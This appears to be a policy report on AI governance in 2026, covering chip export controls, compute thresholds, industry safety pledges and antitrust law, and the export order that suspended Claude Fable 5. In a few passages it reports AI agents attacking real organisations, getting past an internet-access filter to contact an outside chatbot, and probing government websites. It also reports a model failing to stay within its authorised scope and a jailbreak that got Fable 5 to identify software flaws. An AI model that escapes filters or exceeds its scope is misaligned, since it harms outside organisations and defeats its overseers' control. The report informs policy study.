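A court could still weaken the rule. The bureau used to tell companies that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, and it supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over such rentals. The bill has passed only the House. WilmerHale therefore doubts that existing law authorises every part of the rule. The bureau also claims that some earlier rentals were already illegal, which is likely to lead to further disputes.

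The same rule formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its export controls on model parameters, which officials had never enforced. Export law can still apply to a finished model, as in the suspension of Claude Fable 5, described later.

### Megaspeed

Officials can act slowly even when they have a suspect. In 2024, US investigators began investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, over concerns that it was helping Chinese buyers get restricted chips. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, according to Raj, in *Explained*. But the Commerce Department did not blacklist the company until 23 November 2026.

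Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. If the equipment cost $40,000 per chip, that would be about 115,000 chips. The allegation that Megaspeed diverted chips to China is unproven. The company denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged it by late November.

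Officials did not have to prove diversion before acting. They put Megaspeed and six related or similar companies on the Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell them anything that US export law covers, and the bureau will refuse those licences by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the decision rests on a "significant risk" of diversion, not on a finding that any occurred. Listing a company restrains it far more quickly than a lawsuit would, provided officials are willing to do it and the company still needs new chips.

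The search for evidence doesn't explain all of the delay. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that his department had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months. A domestic regulator would face the same pressure from the large companies it supervised.

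The difference between smuggling and renting also matters for enforcement. An inspector counting servers could have found some missing if Megaspeed had moved chips from Malaysia to China, but would have found every chip in place if it only rented them to Alibaba.

### The 2027 defence bill and chip tracking

Congress may soon turn some of these controls into law. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott approved adding three measures to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century but had not yet voted on this one.

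| Measure | What it would do | What officials would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, and limit remote access to advanced chips | Chips' performance and who rents them |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Where the chips are |
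| Match Act | Restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, after a period of negotiation with allies, and require permission to service restricted machines already there | What foreign factories buy and who repairs it |

The AI Overwatch Act's remote-access provisions could settle some doubts about the November rule's legal basis. The Match Act would work more slowly, but a country that cannot make advanced chips has to keep buying or smuggling them, so officials would have more chances to block those supplies.

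The Chip Security Act would give officials information they lack about where chips are. The usual proposal is for a trusted computer nearby to send a chip a message that only that chip can answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 125 miles in a thousandth of a second, so if the answer comes back within that time, the chip is no more than about 62 miles from the computer. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner without copying the chip's secret key.

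Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections. Nvidia has not said how it will punish customers that refuse.

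Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in. If a chip stops responding, it might be broken, switched off or being smuggled, and someone has to inspect the site to find out. Location checks also can't show who is using a chip.

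### Are training thresholds still useful?

A training threshold determines which developers or models a law covers, but does not deny anyone chips. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations and several US laws use 10^26. The table shows how long different numbers of H100s, running at 40% of their top speed, would take to reach these thresholds.

| Number of chips | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
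|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 750 | 39 days | 1.1 years | 11 years |
| 75,000 | 9 hours | 4 days | 39 days |

The best argument for thresholds is that a developer can apply them before training starts. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A developer that plans to train a 500-billion-parameter model on 40 trillion tokens can multiply the three numbers, get 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and know that SB 53 will cover it. Officials can check the answer against the developer's chips and electricity bills without knowing whether the model will be good at biology.

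Thresholds also spare small companies. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. A run at the lower European threshold of 10^25 costs about $14 million, which more developers can afford. Epoch AI, a research institute, had counted over 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025.

But the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance keeps falling as developers find more efficient methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that it had halved about every eight months. At that rate, in two years a developer could match today's 10^26 model with an eighth of the operations. DeepSeek's V3, for example, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the formula above, a third of the European threshold, yet it performed about as well as leading American models of 2024 on many tests.

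*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think that thresholds will last longer than this suggests. It finds that much of the measured progress came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, and that small models have improved far more slowly than people had assumed. If so, a developer with 750 chips gains less from new algorithms than one with 75,000. Still, V3 shows that a moderately large run can produce a capable model.

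Developers also use more computing power after the main training run. In January 2025, DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a model that reasons step by step, and later put the cost of that extra training at about $294,000. Epoch AI estimated later in 2025 that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the weaker GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into this later training. It expected OpenAI's next models to need more computing power again, partly because developers were rapidly scaling up the later training too. A law can deal with part of the problem by counting the computing power used in all training, as SB 53 does.

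Counting all training still leaves out the computing power used to run a model. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 raised its score on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI from 76% to 88% by using 172 times as much computing power on the same questions. Its parameters did not change, so the extra computing power would not have counted toward any training threshold. Chip controls address this better, because a company with fewer chips has less computing power for both training and running models.

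Distillation is a bigger problem for thresholds. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly written with R1's help, to train much smaller models that reasoned surprisingly well. Only the compute used to train the smaller model counts towards a threshold, even though that model relies on the larger one. A law could count the larger model's training compute too, but officials would have to prove where the examples came from.

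*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. This seems right for a disclosure law, because covering a developer by mistake does little harm. But falling below the threshold is a poor reason to assume that a model is safe. A cap on training has to be much more precise, because an imprecise one would ban useful models above the threshold and allow dangerous ones below it.

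### What a cap would need

Capping American training runs would require a new law, since export controls do not apply to chips that stay in the country. The cap would be fairly easy to enforce at first, because only a few companies can afford the largest runs and their data centres are visible in satellite images. Officials would need a register of large groups of chips, reports from cloud providers and the right to inspect.

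A cloud provider can calculate the most computation a customer could have done on its chips without reading the customer's code. Running continuously for 60 days, 5,000 rented H100s can do at most about 2.6 × 10^25 operations at normal precision, so the provider can rule out a run of 10^26 operations from the bill alone. But a customer could rent that much from each of four providers and combine the results, so a regulator would have to collect the reports in one place. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models. Enforcing a cap would require the same information about domestic customers.

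Inspectors would then have to find out what the largest groups of chips were doing. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests that chips regularly save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could later repeat small parts of the run and check whether the results match. A developer might object that this would expose its secrets, and rival governments certainly would. So inspectors might have to work in the developer's building, on computers that both sides had checked.

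An American cap would restrict American developers but not Chinese ones, the reverse of today's export controls. In November 2025 the research institute MIRI published a detailed plan for an international cap, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and banned further training of an existing model if that training used more than 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would be legal but monitored.

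These limits are very strict. DeepSeek's V3 used three times as much training compute as the main one would allow. MIRI sets that limit so low partly to leave a margin for better algorithms, and would also restrict research into them. Countries would have to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a facility that inspectors could monitor. As the table shows, 16 H100s would take five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a developer with fewer could do little harm to the agreement before its chips were obsolete.

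The weakest step is finding the chips that companies have already bought. A hidden group of 750 H100s could break the main limit in 39 days while drawing about one megawatt, an ordinary amount for a factory. If inspectors had to account for only the 879,868 chips that the United States approved for China by May 2026, and found 99.9% of them, the missing 880 would be enough. MIRI would rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice to find such groups, and a country that feared losing access to new chips might decide not to cheat. But the Megaspeed investigation involved only one company, whose American supplier kept sales records, and after two years officials had still not publicly established where its chips went. Governments could leave inspectors fewer untracked chips to find later by registering new ones now.

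## Industry agreements: the White House accord and earlier pledges

Companies can adopt a pledge just by signing it, whereas a cap on training would need new laws and thousands of inspections. A pledge can also cover things that are hard to write into law, such as how a company supervises a model during training. But companies can usually abandon a pledge as easily as they made it.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Some commentators also refer to a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but this is the title of the same accord, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety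 accord with tech CEOs*.

### What the six companies promised

In the one-page accord, each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The promise covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to accidents like the Hugging Face attack, which a licensing requirement for model releases would not cover.

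The companies set dates for these promises when they met administration officials on 3 December. The table is based on the White House statement, as CNA quoted it.

| Promise in the accord | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models | Announce a process for introducing them by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems | Form it by 31 December |
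| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees all this | "Aim to" have it meet by 31 January to review compliance |

A company must hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the minimum standards, so the auditor may not know at first what it is supposed to check. No deadline has been announced for finishing an audit. The companies have also not fully defined the "critical areas" that their controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which relays a report by Semafor.

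The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Google's auditor might spend six months inside the company trying to get models past its controls while Meta's spends a week reading documents, and both companies would have kept their promise. The signatories could make their audits more consistent by writing common standards. Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* reports that they agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in 2023. California may also help, because it passed laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

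### If a company misses a deadline

Neither the accord nor the December statement sets a penalty. A company that still has no auditor on 1 January will have broken a promise that Trump called morally binding, but it won't have broken the law. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the December meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The deadlines at least make some failures easy to spot, such as not hiring an auditor by 31 December.

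The officials closest to supervising the accord belong to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the group had formally adopted its charter. This started a 120-day period, ending about 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI.

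*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the accord, and Michael will build a system for developers to report hacks and other incidents. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". But they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

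The Cato Institute complains that nobody knows which agency judges whether a company has kept its commitments, or what counts as failing. It also reports Michael's claim that the government would probably impose export controls on a company that does not "cooperate", as it did with Claude Fable 5 (described later). Losing the right to offer a model to foreigners would cost a large developer far more than any fine under SB 53. But the threat is too vague to enforce a deadline well, because a company cannot tell whether hiring an auditor three weeks late would bring export controls, or whether hiring one on time would protect it if it annoyed the president about something else.

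Existing laws could give some of the promises more force. The FTC could bring a deception case against a company that falsely announced it had hired an independent auditor, and a company selling shares would run a similar risk if it misled investors. If a large developer writes the accord's promises into its safety framework, SB 53 requires the developer to keep them for as long as they remain in the framework. These laws also give a company that misses a deadline a reason to say as little as possible about it.

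### What earlier pledges produced

President Biden negotiated similar promises in 2023. Seven companies signed in July and eight more in September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments*. The companies made eight commitments, including testing models before release, protecting unreleased models from theft, helping people recognise AI-generated content and reporting publicly on what their models could and could not do.

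In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric for the eight commitments to score all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft, with an average of 17% and 11 companies scoring zero.

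The study measures how far outsiders could check the companies' promises, which was not very far for most companies and most promises. A company that scored zero for protecting its models might have had excellent security without disclosing it, and another might have earned marks for describing security that didn't work.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries signed a second set of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The companies promised that by the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish safety frameworks describing the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

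By March 2025, METR had found 12 published frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had not put a number on the risk they would accept or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, which suggests that sharing good practice would help a lot but would not be enough. However, the criteria are demanding, and a well-written framework does not guarantee careful conduct.

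Companies also missed deadlines. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and said it would finish it within three months, but took six.

Laws have since closed several of these gaps. SB 53 requires the largest developers to have safety frameworks that include measures against theft, and to issue reports on the day they release a model. If the accord's signatories keep their word, all six will also have outside auditors, which Illinois will require of large developers from 2028. But neither SB 53 nor the accord specifies how dangerous a model must be before a company has to stop.

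### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, a clearer promise to stop than most of its rivals had made. It dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

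This condition cancels the promise in a close race, when a developer is most tempted to cut corners. But a pause by one company also achieves less in a close race, because rivals soon build the same thing. In the example of developers A and B, if both are going fast and A alone becomes careful, the expected harm to outsiders falls from 12 to 6, but A's profit falls from 4 to 2 while B's doubles. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic changed its policy, but it did not prevent the change.

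A promise among several developers can survive if each expects to lose more later than it would gain by cheating. Suppose developers A and B have promised to be careful, but A secretly goes fast on one release and earns 8 instead of 5. If B notices and goes fast from then on, A earns 4 instead of 5 on each later release, so it loses its gain of 3 after three releases. If B takes two releases to notice, A gains 6 and takes six releases to lose it. A developer that expects one big breakthrough to decide the race may not care about losses that far away. Outside evaluators make cheating less attractive by shortening the time before rivals find out.

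Other industries have tried similar agreements, with mixed results. American chemical companies adopted a safety programme called Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, which killed thousands of people in India. For years the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that member companies improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies that had not joined.

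American nuclear power companies did better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts to inspect every plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees attributes much of the institute's success to the companies' fear that one bad operator could ruin them all. There were only a few dozen companies, their insurer paid attention to the inspections, and a federal regulator could shut a plant down. In 1987, the regulator closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then criticised the owner's management so severely that it helped force out the company's leaders.

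Like the nuclear institute, the accord has few members. If each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping a promise, all six would keep it 74% of the time, compared with 44% for all 16 signatories of Biden's commitments. But the small membership leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer. The accord also provides for outside auditors, but it has no equivalent of the regulator that closed Peach Bottom.

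A credible threat of legislation could partly make up for this. The threat comes from Congress rather than Trump, who has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Democrats will control Congress from January, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its promises into law. The signatories therefore have a reason to meet the first deadlines visibly, though doing so would also let them argue that Congress has no need to act.

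### Will a developer stop alone?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 without waiting for their rivals. Most of that work was reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The dates and lengths of these stoppages come mainly from the companies' own accounts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Press Trust of India and Reuters reported the events of late September.

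| Developer | What it stopped | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, as it announced on 18 August | Training resumed |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The run went ahead |
| Anthropic | Cyber tests run by outside organisations, and its riskier RL exercises | Several weeks for the RL exercises, as it disclosed on 31 August | It announced stronger security measures |
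| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | From late September, with no end date announced | It said it would resume when confident in new safeguards |

So developers will pause on their own, at least after an accident. The August pauses came after the companies' own models attacked real organisations. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI's September pause came after an agent got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, but the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites. A company whose own agents are escaping has selfish reasons to stop, such as avoiding lawsuits, but it has much less reason to stop for a danger that has not yet embarrassed it.

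The August pauses probably did not set OpenAI back much. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large training run. Its rivals were also dealing with escaped models, so it may not have lost much ground to them.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint. Reuters reported that the company had dropped a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI gave up a product because it might harm customers and outsiders. But it could still have used the model internally, and it could reverse the decision without anyone's approval. Anthropic's pause came six months after it had dropped its pledge, which suggests that a company's circumstances can matter more than its written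 promises.

### Amodei's three steps

Many people inside the companies think that one company stopping on its own is not enough. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the signatories asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI development.

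Dario Amodei went further on 12 September, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to help build their successors and that the Hugging Face attack showed what badly behaved agents might do once they were more capable. He thought that within six to 12 months such agents might be able to take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

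He did not ask for training to stop. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows the practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
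2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while keeping advanced chips away from China.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Unlike an auditor who visits once a year, an evaluator with employee-like access could have seen OpenAI's security alert of 27 June and asked why the hacking tests were continuing. The accord does not specify how much access its auditors must have, so their access may end up closer to that of an annual visitor.

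The second step is much harder, partly because developers may mean different things by slowing down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's essay, thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would limit misuse by customers but, like requiring a licence to release a model, would not restrict what developers do in-house.

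In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives are dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A limit on everyone's progress tends to preserve the leader's position, so a company in Anthropic's place might support one even if it cared nothing about safety. But the leader also gives up the chance to extend its lead, and a proposal can be in a company's interest and still be a good idea. The objection is weaker against permanent evaluators than against limits on the pace of development, because evaluators do not hold rivals back.

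### When slowing down together is illegal

US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which could include an agreement to improve products more slowly. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this reduces the value of what subscribers buy.

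The plaintiffs object to companies slowing down together for the sake of safety, but not to one company doing so on its own. According to CBS News, they argue that rivals have no right to agree that competing is too dangerous.

The Supreme Court took a similar view in 1978. An association of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already chosen competition, and the engineers had no authority to decide otherwise. Developers who agreed to cap their models' capabilities would face the same difficulty, even if the danger were real.

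The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. They rely largely on the public support that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, gave Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. But supporting a proposal is not agreeing to carry it out, and OpenAI's specific promise was to admit evaluators, which does not make ChatGPT any worse. The July letter is also weak evidence because it asked the government to act, and antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying for new laws.

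Even a weak antitrust claim may discourage cooperation, because plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses. Suppose a slowdown cost 50 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year. Their losses would be $1.2 billion, and the companies would owe $3.6 billion if they lost the case. In the earlier example, an agreement to be careful is worth $2 billion to A and B combined, so they would refuse to sign if they thought their chance of losing was more than about 56%.

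The accord carries less of this risk because it covers controls and audits and does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. But its signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring thinks may raise antitrust concerns. Trump's signature would not protect the signatories, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had knowingly gone along with it.

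Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Rivals could then warn each other about, for example, a new way for agents to escape, without worrying that a court would find their meeting illegal. But a waiver for conversations might not cover an agreement to limit training. Altman replied that developers did not need to wait for an exemption to start giving the public more confidence in their safety. This is true of measures each company can take separately, such as admitting evaluators.

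The Justice Department can already tell companies by letter whether it intends to challenge a plan. But these letters do not bind private plaintiffs, such as those who brought the September lawsuit. Only Congress can protect companies from private suits, and it has done so before. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they follow a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises for national defence. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Another law limits plaintiffs to recovering their actual losses when they sue over certain research ventures and standards bodies that have registered with the authorities.

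An exemption of this kind for AI should probably require government officials to attend the meetings and publish what the companies agree to. Otherwise developers could use safety talks to divide up customers or keep out new competitors. The exemption should also expire after a year or two unless Congress renews it, so that companies have to show what they did with the extra time.

Congress could avoid the problem by setting the same limits for every developer, since companies don't need to agree with one another to obey a law. At the end of November, Amodei put more weight on legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed principles for an AI law.

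## An order against one capability: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the Trump administration took Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 off the market because officials were worried about its ability to find and exploit security flaws in software. The administration did not wait for a new law or an industry agreement. It used existing export law, which Congress wrote mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign adversaries.

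Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that protect computer systems, through Project Glasswing. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have had roughly the abilities of Mythos 5.

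The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and from *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service analysis by Harris and Cho.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gave an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to about 50 partners |
| 2 June | President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government testing of frontier models |
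| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to both models, and Anthropic closed them to everyone |
| 26 June | The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions |
| 1 July | Anthropic reopened Fable 5 worldwide, with a new classifier |

Harris and Cho attribute the withdrawal to the Defense Department in one place, apparently by mistake. Anthropic said at the time that its notice came from the Commerce Department, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

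### An export order that reached Americans

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

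Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses it to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export, and the requirement applies immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has often sent such letters to stop chip sales to particular customers, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes it as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

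The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, such as a French engineer working in Boston, because US export law treats giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country. Blocking users in other countries would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many customers had also built the models into their own software, and Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of those companies' employees too. It therefore closed both models to everyone.

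The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

It is doubtful whether export law reaches this far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but restricted access for all foreigners. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to serve even foreigners with no connection to those countries or to military intelligence.

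Using a model over the internet may also not be an export. The user sends a request and gets an answer, but never receives the model's parameters. The Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. It could argue that access to the model is an export because it lets foreign developers distil the model. But under its rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct some of the source code from it.

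Rozenshtein considers a narrower argument, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That argument would justify a ban on all foreign users only if Anthropic's safeguards could not stop such answers, and whether they could was in dispute. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The department withdrew the order a week later, which made an early ruling less likely.

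Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) shows that the Biden administration's unenforced export control on model parameters was still in the regulations in June, although Rozenshtein describes it as already rescinded. The control would not have covered Anthropic's customers anyway, because they never received the parameters.

### The disputed bypass

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify software flaws. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable, according to Rozenshtein. The German broadcaster DW reported that US officials feared foreign militaries or intelligence services could exploit flaws that such models find.

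Anthropic described something much less serious. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, the company said it had seen the technique reveal a few minor flaws that were already known. In its account of 30 June, it added that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which was worse than the first statement suggested. But Anthropic said every other model it tested could write the same code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

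Most outside experts who commented sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the order (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). The government has not published its evidence, so the public cannot compare it with Anthropic's account.

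The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter arrived. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in October that the restrictions came within two hours of a refusal (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). An unnamed official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also said the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

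Anthropic's two statements do not mention a request. In them, the company says that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and that Lutnick's letter gave no details. The officials' accounts make it likely that someone did ask Anthropic to act. But nobody has shown what evidence came with the request, so it is hard to judge whether refusing was reckless.

### OpenAI's approved customers

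OpenAI restricted its next model at the government's request, without an order. In late June, Sam Altman told staff that officials wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of partners and would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology.

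OpenAI sent customers' names to the government and received feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). About 20 customers had access to the model when the preview began on 26 June. After more testing by CAISI, OpenAI announced on 7 July that the model would be publicly available two days later.

The White House denied that it had approved the release. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official said that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, that testing is voluntary, and that the June executive order rules out mandatory licensing.

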